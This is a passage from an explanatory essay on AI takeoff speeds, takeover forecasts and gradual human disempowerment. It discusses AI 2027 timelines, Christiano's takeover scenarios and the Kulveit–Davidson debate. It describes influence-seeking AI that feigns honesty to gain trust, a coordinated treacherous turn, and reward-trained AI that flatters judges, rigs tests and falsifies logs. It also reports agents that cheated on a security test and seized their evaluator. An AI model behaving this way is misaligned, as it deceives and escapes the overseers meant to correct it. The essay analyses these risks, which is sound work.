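The most detailed attack came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) argued that the model lacked a sound basis. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response, notes that much of the critique targets the unjustified assumption that the time horizon grows super-exponentially. The respondent had already distrusted that assumption enough to set its probability to about zero when trying out the code.

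The assumed shape of the curve can matter more than anything known about current systems. Suppose an AI system has a time horizon of one hour, and the next doubling takes four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, the horizon reaches 1,024 hours, about half a year of full-time work, after 40 months. If each doubling instead takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 1,024 hours after 26 months and becomes infinite after 40. That date doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so a system that began at one minute would reach infinity in the same month if its first doubling also took four months.

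Lifland read the critique before publication and released an updated model in June 2025. titotal thought it dealt with some of the objections but that most still stood. The authors replied that their model was imperfect but the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it allowed others to find its faults. In July they pushed back its median date for the superhuman coder by a year and a half. They later corrected a graph because they had produced its original curve incorrectly. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a third view of the dispute, finds that much of it is about how closely a model has to match past data, and considers titotal too strict in several places.

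By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had moved some way towards titotal's position and listed "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon a fully automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people who disagree about the shape of the curve get vastly different dates. The group also added the time needed to train a new model before a software improvement can take effect, a delay its earlier model had left out. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, which is consistent with Ord's argument about generation times.

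The critique casts doubt on the dates much more than on the order of events. A company could lose control of its research system in 2027 or in 2040 through the same sequence of hidden goals, ambiguous warnings and a close vote. But the speed of the takeoff is also an estimate. AI 2027 starts with a guess at how long humans alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, then divides it by a guess at how much AI would speed up the work. If both guesses make progress look too fast, the committee has years to study Agent-4.

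### How the scenario compares with events so far

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The figure depends on how one combines the predictions, and a simple average of them all gives 75 percent.

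The scenario had AI systems solving 85 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons were on schedule according to the corrected graph, but advanced only two-thirds as fast as in the original. In the story, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but the authors estimated that the real leader was at most two months ahead of the next American company. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) reworks the scenario with two rivals one month behind.

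The authors use the gradings to push back the scenario's dates. The scenario was published about a quarter of the way through 2025, and its takeoff lasts from the start to the end of 2027. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the 1.75 years before takeoff become 2.7 and the one-year takeoff lasts about a year and a half, so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the authors got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

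In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of real progress to between 70 and 90 percent of the scenario's, and Kokotajlo settled on about 75. The Project thought its early 2026 chapter, on automated coding, had been very accurate. The next chapter, in which China merges its AI companies into one national project, had mostly not come true. If the darker ending unfolded at 75 percent of its original pace, humans would lose control at the end of 2028 and die in the spring of 2032. There is no evidence yet for the second date, since the gradings mostly measure software, computing power and money, not how quickly robots could build factories. Accurate forecasts of steady progress through 2026 would also be little evidence for the fiftyfold acceleration predicted for the year after, which isn't due yet.

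### When the authors now expect an automated coder

Most of the group's forecasts now concern the "automated coder", a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. A company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster over the preceding months than either had expected.

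The August forecast depends most on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently doubles their speed, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. On these estimates, the extra speed must grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. The group's full model allows the doubling time to shorten and gives somewhat earlier dates.

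The answer is very sensitive to the starting speed-up, which nobody has measured well. A study by METR found speed-ups between 1.04 and 1.2 times, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The same calculation gives spring 2029 if it starts from 1.2 and spring 2030 if it starts from 1.04. Anthropic's employees reported a rise from 1.25 to 4 times within seven months. But the lower figure is a median among heavy users and the higher one is a geometric mean from a later survey, so the two aren't quite comparable, and programmers may overrate how much AI helps them.

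A reader of the forecast raised a deeper objection in the comments on the AI Futures Project's site. The reader argued that an AI that makes programmers twenty times as fast may still be useless without them, so evidence of work done without a programmer should count for much more. The reply was that AI will take over the work continuously, so the speed-up is a fair measure of how much is left. This is plausible if tasks pass to machines one at a time, but less so if people keep some small part, such as deciding what the software is for, much longer than the rest.

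Two other methods, based on company revenue and on time horizons, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have favoured values that fitted their existing beliefs.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved the group's medians slightly earlier. According to a reader who quoted Kokotajlo's forecast page, he gives even odds that AI will match top human experts at virtually all mental work by November 2028, and his most likely year has moved from 2027 to 2028. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast that month, gives a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. The gap between Kokotajlo and Lifland hasn't narrowed,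 which Lifland called "somewhat concerning" in the discussion of the update. Someone there asked whether Astra, a new model from OpenAI, had changed the forecast, and was told it had not, because the forecast already assumes that stronger systems will appear every few months.

All the August figures assume that AI companies go as fast as the technology allows. The authors had never settled whether their earlier forecasts made the same assumption, and in practice some authors had ignored the chance that governments would step in. If a law, a treaty or a voluntary pause slows the work, the dates will be too early even if the model is right.

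## Christiano's account: years of visible change, then a loss of control

After Hanson, the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of his long debate with Yudkowsky, calls him the holder of the "gradualist torch". He still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. Like Hanson, he expected AI to change the whole economy before any system could dominate it. But he thought people might lose control at the end of those changes, and by November 2026 he feared this could happen within a year.

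### How fast a slow takeoff is

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, as quoted by the research group AI Impacts, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year.

If world output doubles in four years, it grows by about 19 percent a year, and if it doubles in one year, it grows by 100 percent. China grew by about 10 percent a year during its long boom, so in the opening years of a slow takeoff the whole world would grow nearly twice as fast as China did. If the one-year doubling came immediately after the four-year doubling, output would quadruple in five years. At today's growth rate of 3 percent, quadrupling takes about 47 years.

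*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep. In Davidson's model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because people can usually build a worse version of a technology before they build a good one, and a worse version of human-level AI would already be very useful. AI that could make the economy grow by 50 percent a year should therefore arrive earlier, probably years earlier, than AI that could make it grow by 100 percent. The most powerful systems would then appear in a world that weaker ones had already radically changed. He named nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to the pattern of worse versions coming first.

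Christiano thought the best argument against his view was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which have fairly similar brains but very different achievements. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas companies would work hard to make every early AI system useful.

Output may also be a poor gauge of AI progress. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily for years while it was still too small a part of the economy to affect total output. A reply to it, evidently by Christiano, tests this with a simple model in which AI replaces workers perfectly, so that world output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching humans to producing three times as much, since 1 + 1 becomes 1 + 3. Four years before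 AI matched humans, it produced only 1/81 as much as they did. Total output therefore almost doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow.

If AI output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling of total output comes when AI output rises from half of human output to twice human output. Total output grows by only about half in the four years before that, so the takeoff counts as fast. Few people living through either case could tell which one they were in. By the time of the reply, Christiano had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, but nearly all of it was for cases close to this boundary. He gave less than 10 percent to a truly abrupt jump. He also expected the takeoff to be slower than in the model, because AI would need human help for some time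 and computers take time to build.

### Getting what we can measure

Growth figures don't show who is in control. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) addresses that question by describing two ways humans could lose control, one after the other in the same world.

The first begins with the fact that machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly. Reducing the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and persuading a voter is easier than helping him work out what he wants. As AI gets better at hitting such targets, the targets diverge from what people wanted. A police department's software might reduce complaints by making them harder to file. An investor might own shares in increasingly profitable companies while advisers manipulate him into thinking his money has achieved something.

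For a while people can notice these problems and choose better targets. Eventually that job also becomes too complicated for humans, so they give it to AI systems, which pursue measurable targets of their own. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, because they really are getting richer. A country that slows down falls behind the others. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", and other researchers have since studied similar processes under the name "gradual disempowerment".

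### Systems that seek influence

The second way is more violent. Training tries out a huge number of behaviors and keeps the ones that score well. A system that seeks influence for its own purposes will also score well, because doing the job well brings it more work, access and trust.

Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, while few match what its makers intend. On the other hand, training changes systems gradually, and one might settle into doing roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to benefit from seeking influence.

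If influence-seekers did appear, they would be hard to remove. When people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain responsibility. Once the systems can outthink their human inspectors, other AI systems have to inspect them, and those come from the same kind of training. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) described a world in which AI systems run factories and investment firms, write most code, would fight any war and mostly monitor one another. He thought that if they all wanted to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed. He expected them to have this ability even in good futures, where they don't want to use it. By contrast, he thought people would probably have been all right if every deep-learning system of early 2023 had turned on them.

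### Why the last step is sudden

A steady build-up can end in an abrupt break. Suppose a country hands another four percentage points of its vital work to machines every year, and in an emergency people can take back at most 20 percent of all vital work. If a cyberattack disables half of the machines when they do 40 percent of the work, 20 percent is left undone, and people can barely cover it. A year later machines do 44 percent, and the same attack leaves 22 percent undone, which is more than people can cover, even though the machines took on no more work that year than in any other. Hospitals then lack power and power stations lack deliveries, so more systems fail. In practice the limit would come sooner, because people forget how to do work that they no longer do.

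The systems' incentives change at about the same point, much as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Once people can't recover, a system that seeks influence has more to gain by securing its position after the collapse than by continuing to please its owners. This change affects all such systems at once, so they could turn on people at the same time without planning it together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could trigger this. Christiano calls the result a correlated automation failure.

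People can rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but after this one the influence-seeking systems would still be running, and people probably could not get rid of them. There might also be little warning. If people deal well with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that frightens them into acting.

The end could also be quiet. Generals might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it, and any attempt to restore control would depend on the same machines. A commenter on the essay complained that its wording leads readers to overlook force. By then, the commenter thought, the only armies worth having would be robotic, so systems in conflict with humanity would also hold the weapons. Some rival systems might still side with humans, as they might in a planned revolt.

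### The Hinton Lectures

In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI. He said then that he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). From November 9 to 11 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI.

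Christiano began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover, he meant that AI systems would make the decisions on Earth as humans do now, and that even Donald Trump would be as powerless against them as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after the transition.

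Christiano saw meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months. BetaKit (2026) quotes him on the second night as saying six to 18 months. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would expect the chance of a takeover to be "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real odds were much lower, because he didn't expect developers to go that fast, but he thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic government responses.

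His explanation of why AI would rebel has stayed much the same since the 2023 talk. An AI trained to get high marks may flatter the people who judge it, rig the tests, falsify the logs or, in the extreme case, take control away from everyone who could lower its marks. When people punish the cheating they catch, the AI learns either not to cheat or to cheat only where nobody will notice. In 2023 Christiano couldn't say which. By 2026 he believed models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He cites as evidence the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents cheated on a security test, attacked an outside company and took over the system that was evaluating them.

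### Why he came to expect acceleration

Infobae reports that in the second lecture Christiano put the chance of a sustained acceleration of AI progress at about two-thirds, up from even odds two months earlier. He had only low confidence in the data behind this. He raised his estimate partly because he thought AI had made more progress in mathematics during October than in the whole preceding decade. Machine learning resembles mathematics but is messier and depends more on computing power, though AI companies are putting far more money and effort into automating machine learning. He also cited a Center for AI Safety test made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI systems now did about 40 percent of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2 percent a year before.

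The other main reason was a report by METR, whose researchers had spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic. According to *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, they found that the company was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Critics quoted in the essay objected that Anthropic had removed much of the data from the public version, and that its spending on computing power had grown even faster than its models' abilities.

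A takeover in 2027 would not follow the slow takeoff that Christiano described in 2018. At 3 percent a year, world output grows by about 13 percent in four years, far short of the doubling in his account. The years of visible change were supposed to give the public time to see what was coming, but an acceleration could now happen mostly inside a few companies. Christiano complained in Toronto that these companies hold the key information. He had already written in 2019 that if takeoff were fast enough, the same problems would arise within an AI laboratory rather than across the world.

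### Fitting the estimates together

In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. Some of his November figures look much more alarming. Infobae takes the September figures from Gizmodo, and Inc. Russia (2026) reports the same numbers. Fortune's *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023) gives his older estimates. Shortly after the lectures, he gave more figures in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

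| Date | Event | Time limit or condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Takeover with many or most people dead | None given | 10–20% |
| Spring 2023 | "Doom" | Shortly after human-level AI | Up to 50% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | Within one year | 4% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | Within three years | 15% |
| November 2026 | Takeover | Within three years | "High risk" |
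| November 2026 | Takeover | If developers build as fast as they can | About 50% |
| November 2026 | Loss of control | Within one year | "More like" 10% than 1% |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within one year, if nobody slows down | About one in three |

Different conditions explain most of the conflict. A 15 percent chance of losing control of the world is a high risk by any ordinary standard. The coin-flip estimate has no deadline and applies only if developers go as fast as they can, while the September figures appear to allow for the chance that they will be more careful. For example, if a full-speed race carried a 50 percent risk and a slower course 5 percent, a 22 percent chance of a full-speed race would give an overall risk of about 15 percent.

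The one-year estimate may really have risen, but his wording is too loose to show by how much. Four percent is closer to 1 percent if we compare differences, but closer to 10 percent if we compare ratios. His greater confidence in acceleration explains only a modest rise. Even if all of the three-year risk depended on acceleration, raising the probability of acceleration from one-half to two-thirds would raise that risk only from 15 percent to 20 percent.

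In 2023 Christiano already put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI as high as 50-50. Since then he has mainly changed his mind about when such AI might arrive. He told Patel that his most obvious forecasting mistake had been expecting slower progress.

He also warned his audience in Toronto against taking any of these numbers too seriously. There is no quantitative model of an AI takeover, and no set of similar past events to estimate a frequency from. A figure of 10, 50 or 90 percent would be "an expression of someone's subjective opinion".

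### Hinton and the sceptics

When Hinton introduced Christiano on the second night, he said that people could still avoid these risks if they took the warning seriously, and he called on governments and technology companies to stop denying the threat. On November 11 Hinton described the idea that a takeover could come within 18 months as terrifying and said he would tell a group of government leaders about it that Friday, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). In December 2024 he had put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent. Hinton's knowledge of neural networks gives his support weight, but it doesn't count as a second estimate of the timing because he was repeating Christiano's.

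Marcus had already told Business Insider that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but that he saw no credible scenario for human extinction in the near term. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* presents this remark alongside Christiano's warning, though Marcus was not replying to the lectures. His remark was also about extinction, and a takeover could leave most people alive. To reject Christiano's forecast, he would also have to show that AI systems won't soon be able to seize power, or won't try.

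Other sceptics doubt the acceleration. In September the futurist Ramez Naam calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same. His essay came out before October's results in mathematics and METR's report. A doubling of the pace would not by itself refute him, because AI can speed up research considerably without the feedback sustaining itself.

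Some people who share Christiano's fears think the reaction has gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi says humanity could realistically pass the point of no return in 2027 but probably won't, and worries that others now expect superintelligence that year.

An AI that cheats on a test also might not go on to take over the world. thezvi, commenting on the Patel interview, notes that it might stop once it had its reward, decide that going further was too risky, or get caught while people could still undo the damage. Christiano's short timeline requires at least one system to avoid all three outcomes while people still run most institutions and could do without AI if they had to. In his 2019 account, people had already lost the ability to do without AI before the machines turned on them.

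## Gradual disempowerment: losing control without a revolt

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that growing dependence on AI could end in catastrophe even if machines never turn on people the way they do in Christiano's account. In this process, which they call gradual disempowerment, AI improves in small steps, companies and governments replace people wherever machines do better, and humans permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state.

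### Why institutions have needed people

Voters can dismiss a government, and customers can stop buying from a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people also have a less visible influence, which comes from being needed. Companies need workers, who can quit, and armies need soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments need tax revenue from people who are healthy and skilled enough to earn. Even a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects therefore has reasons to keep them fed, educated and not too angry. This may partly explain why even very bad governments have seldom starved or killed most of their people. Rulers would lose those reasons if machines could do the work, generate the tax revenue and fight.

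People first lose their wages and then their role in business decisions, because a manager who checks every choice slows the firm down. Officials come to rely on AI to draft laws, assess claims and police the streets, and the government has less to fear from citizens whose work and taxes it no longer needs.

The argument about culture is less familiar. A movement that left its followers unable to work or raise children used to die out with them, but it can keep spreading once machines do the work. AI systems would also produce most of what people read and watch, and keep many of them company.

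Losses in one area weaken people in the others. People with less money can't pay for newspapers and campaigns that defend their interests. If they mostly read that machines make better decisions, they vote for politicians who hand over more decisions, and those politicians relax the rules that kept people in jobs. One of the paper's authors worries most about the spread of the belief that handing AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible, is good. But the feedback could run the other way. All three areas serve people fairly well today, so voters with money and good information might keep them that way, and the paper doesn't fully explain why the harmful direction is more likely.

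### A state that no longer lives on wages

In an imaginary democracy, the government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages and wage earners' spending and the rest from companies. If everyone stops work for a week, the lost wages and spending alone reduce the government's yearly revenue by about 1.5 percent, and the companies stop producing too.

Over the next twenty years, automated firms take over nearly all production. The government now raises $200 billion, $190 billion of it from those firms. A week-long strike costs the government only 0.1 percent of its revenue, and the factories keep running, so citizens can no longer use strikes to put pressure on it.

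The treasury also no longer has a financial reason to look after them. When a dollar spent on schools brought back $1.20 in later taxes, a finance minister had a reason to spend it even without caring about children. If that dollar now brings back 10 cents, while a dollar spent on power stations brings back $2, school funding depends on the minister's goodwill.

Governments have also relied on citizens to staff the state. Clerks could leak documents, police officers could refuse to beat demonstrators, and a government that lost the loyalty of too many of them fell. Automated offices and drones leave fewer people in a position to refuse.

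People can still vote, but their votes have less influence. A party that wants to restrict the automated firms has to explain how it will pay for the benefits its voters live on, since the firms supply 95 percent of the budget and could move abroad. Voters ask AI assistants from the same firms what the reform would do. If the party wins anyway, its ministers ask an AI to draft the law because nobody in the ministry understands the tax code any more.

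Nobody in this scenario breaks a law, and most citizens may be far richer than their parents, because a government with twice the revenue can afford generous benefits. But the government pays those benefits by choice, and citizens have little left to bargain with if it stops.

Oil states are the closest real comparison. Several of them pay their citizens well and give them little say in government. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Reliance on oil revenue therefore weakens citizens' position but does not determine what happens to them. The comparison is limited, though, because even an oil state needs human soldiers and clerks.

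### No explosion, plot or date

The machines in this example only have to be cheaper than people at the jobs that give people leverage. They don't have to be superintelligent or want power, because the buyers who replace people with them have ordinary reasons for doing so. Humans don't lose control on any single day, because strikes, public spending, refusals and votes lose their force gradually and at different times.

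In this scenario, people lose control through competition rather than a hostile plan. Suppose two firms start out the same size. One lets AI run everything, while the other keeps people in charge and falls another 5 percent behind its rival every year. After fifty years, the second firm is only 8 percent of its rival's size. If keeping people in charge had instead halved the firm's size just once, it would still be half as large as its rival after fifty years. Much of the dispute between *Gradual Disempowerment* and its critics is about which case is more realistic. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that human control will keep putting firms at a disadvantage because checking a machine's work takes time. Critics answer that an AI which really works for its owners can compete as hard as any other and then hand them the proceeds, so the main cost is the one-off expense of making it trustworthy.

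### What "irreversible" would mean

People often delegate decisions without losing power, because they can take the decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost their influence over the direction of civilisation, and they have no realistic way to regain it. The imaginary democracy has clearly met the first condition once voters can no longer change anything that matters. It meets the second when no government could replace the automated firms, or make them obey, without wrecking the supplies people live on.

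Researchers call the route to that point a disempowerment spiral, in which a threat weakens people's ability to respond to it. For example, a gang that bribes a city's police can frighten witnesses more easily, and with fewer witnesses the courts convict fewer of its members. To stop a threat, people have to work out what is wrong, agree on a response and carry it out. Dependence on AI could damage all three abilities if people get their analysis from machines, debate in media filled with machine-made content and govern through offices that machines run.

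The point of no return could pass long before anything terrible happens. People might not notice, because the only sure way to learn whether a government can still overrule its machines is to try. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly warns that small reductions in human control of armed forces might go unnoticed until commanders have already given up their authority.

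Kulveit illustrates the result with the British monarchy. Tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, but he has no real say in how much they collect or how the government spends it. Formal authority can therefore outlast power by centuries. But the monarchy is a poor example of a quiet loss, because Parliament beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, and later kings knew about both events.

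### Would the owners lose control too?

Davidson, who co-wrote the estimates of returns to AI research, replies in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that people who lose their wages can still own things. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition between easily copied workers may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. He therefore expects a few humans to become enormously powerful while the rest lose out. He doesn't see how the process would also disempower the heads of the leading companies and of the American and Chinese governments, unless the AI was misaligned.

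Kulveit answers that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it, and that people may have little say over income that others collect in their name. Ordinary savers may also fail to own the parts of the economy that grow. In 2025 most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. These are good reasons to fear for ordinary savers, but as Davidson points out, a rule that keeps small investors out helps rich humans, not machines. He seems to have the stronger argument here. The imaginary democracy is a quite convincing example of how citizens could lose power, but it would take a further step for the firms' owners to lose theirs.

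The owners of AI systems could lose control in two ways. First, an owner might accept a bargain in which he stays rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI does as it likes. If enough rivals accept such bargains, those who refuse fall behind. Second, the culture around owners might influence their decisions. Davidson expects rich humans to keep control of culture because they pay for it, but Kulveit notes that anonymous accounts run by people with almost no money already influence what Elon Musk thinks.

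Davidson also built the strongest case he could for the opposing side, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models for sale. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. A growing number of people think it acceptable, even admirable, for AI to pursue aims of its own. Those who insist on truthful assistants keep some control, but they are a shrinking minority. The AI doesn't seek power, but it doesn't fully serve people. Davidson doubts that this would last, because millions of very fast AI systems would spend years researching how to fix it, and would probably either succeed or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

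### Would people notice, and would their AI warn them?

A slow process gives people time to react, and Davidson suggests leaving much of the work on gradual disempowerment until the problems are easier to see. Waiting is risky, partly because there may never be a shock that prompts governments to act, as there was when they tightened airport security after September 11, 2001. The early stages can also feel like a gain in power. A person who types one sentence and gets back a finished film has done something new, even though the machine made nearly every choice in it. People also lose leverage while they wait. In the imaginary democracy, a strike would work best in the early years, but that is when voters have the least reason to call one.

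Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that the gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would hold them back, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organise, countries to adopt AI at different speeds and major conflicts to break out. Such a conflict could start before the machines are very capable because people act on what they expect, just as depositors who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life that people bring about by expecting the technological singularity. He is right that the scenarios need opponents, though his historical comparisons don't show that the opponents would win. His argument does make a smooth decline seem less likely, because gradual pressure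 from machines could lead to a sudden crisis among people, which might save human control or destroy it.

Loyal AI might also protect people without a crisis. If everyone had a truthful and highly capable AI adviser, it could warn them that they were losing power and help them agree on a remedy. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power even though engineers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Kulveit asks whom the AI would be loyal to. If a government's systems serve the state as an institution, the people in office may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve the president personally, the country is moving toward dictatorship. Leaders also already ignore good advice, and a warning does little good if a minister expects to lose the next election by acting on it.

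thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts the danger and says he knows of no good solution. Davidson thinks some proposed solutions could do harm, because humans are selfish and often incompetent, and well-aligned AI might govern much better. He considers that refusing to hand over control in that case could be "a grave mistake". This is partly a disagreement about values. Someone who cares only about how well people live can welcome a good machine government, while someone who thinks people should run their own affairs has lost something even if the government is excellent.

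Others object that an AI able to take over would choose a treacherous turn, because a slow advance would waste its speed and give a suspicious public time to react. That objection assumes a system that wants power, but gradual disempowerment could happen without one. If such a system did exist, it could revolt more easily in a country that had already automated its army and its tax office, which is partly why one of the paper's authors is interested in the subject. The European conquests of the Americas and India took centuries overall, but the decisive campaigns were short, and the invaders had many local allies.

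### What researchers have measured

The research is still thin. In 2025 GideonF, in *the many paths to permanent disempowerment*, called the literature "small but growing", and four of the original paper's authors were his mentors. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flow chart of the economic path, from generally capable AI to displaced workers to people who can't afford what they need to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come after the technology arrives, by making sure that people's needs are met. Meeting those needs would prevent poverty, but people can lose control without being poor, as the citizens of the imaginary democracy did.

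The largest body of data comes from individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' picture of reality, lead them to value judgements that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values. It found serious potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, which could still mean tens of thousands of cases a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. Such conversations had become more common over time, and users tended to rate them more highly than others, which fits Davidson's story about customers who prefer flattery.

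The study doesn't count asking an AI for help or deferring to it as disempowerment. A patient who follows sound medical advice, for example, has lost nothing. The study links its findings to the larger process by suggesting that people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone, and that as they lose their places in important institutions, they will have fewer ways to act on their values. But the data can't show whether that is happening. A government could stop depending on its citizens' taxes even if they all used AI sensibly. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes teaching people to resist such distortions. It finds that its lessons work better against the distortions themselves than against emotional attachment and reliance, but these lessons don't increase voters' bargaining power.

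One could test this directly by tracking the kinds of leverage in the example over time, such as the share of public revenue that depends on human work, or how often officials successfully overrule an AI's recommendation. Taxes on wages and household spending still provide most public revenue in rich countries, so by the first measure the process has hardly begun. Nobody has found the threshold beyond which people could not recover, although Kulveit and colleagues listed finding it as a research priority.

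### Wang's rejection of a "handover"

On November 22, 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He said it was lazy to think that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe. He wanted technology that gives all humans more agency, and thought this would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

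Wang worried mostly about something faster than gradual disempowerment. He found it hard to imagine people controlling AI that improves itself without limits, or a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. But he also denied that safety is the only problem, and so sided with Kulveit against the view that people should gladly hand over control to a safe AI.

The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that Wang didn't say whether Meta itself was on the default path. In a second post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he wrote that the path was "not inevitable" and defended Meta's record, pointing out that it had delayed its Muse model for months and that Mark Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of improving AI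 with AI. Zuckerberg's proposal might slow an intelligence explosion, but it would do nothing to slow gradual disempowerment, which spreads through useful products that people and companies choose to buy.

Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Even such a ban might not prevent gradual disempowerment, because machines well short of superintelligence could replace most workers, clerks and soldiers.

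### Does this deserve to be called a singularity?

Gradual disempowerment is not a mathematical singularity, because no quantity becomes infinite. If the human share of influence halved every ten years, it would be below 1 percent after seventy years but would never reach zero.

Gradual disempowerment isn't an intelligence explosion either, although one could happen at the same time and speed it up. It only partly fits the idea of the singularity as a limit to prediction, because people can foresee its early steps and have described them in papers. If machines later produced laws and culture that no human could follow, the future might become as hard to predict as Vinge expected, even if the change came slowly.

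The remaining sense is the end of the human era, and gradual disempowerment fits it if the loss of control is permanent and includes everyone. If Davidson is right that a few owners would keep control, humans would still decide what happens on Earth, but nearly all people would have no part in those decisions.

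## Automated AI research in 2026 as a test of whether an intelligence explosion has begun

In 2026 the leading AI companies released a good deal of data on the share of their own research that AI now does. The data allow a rough check on Altman's and Musk's claim that the singularity has begun, if by "singularity" they mean an intelligence explosion.

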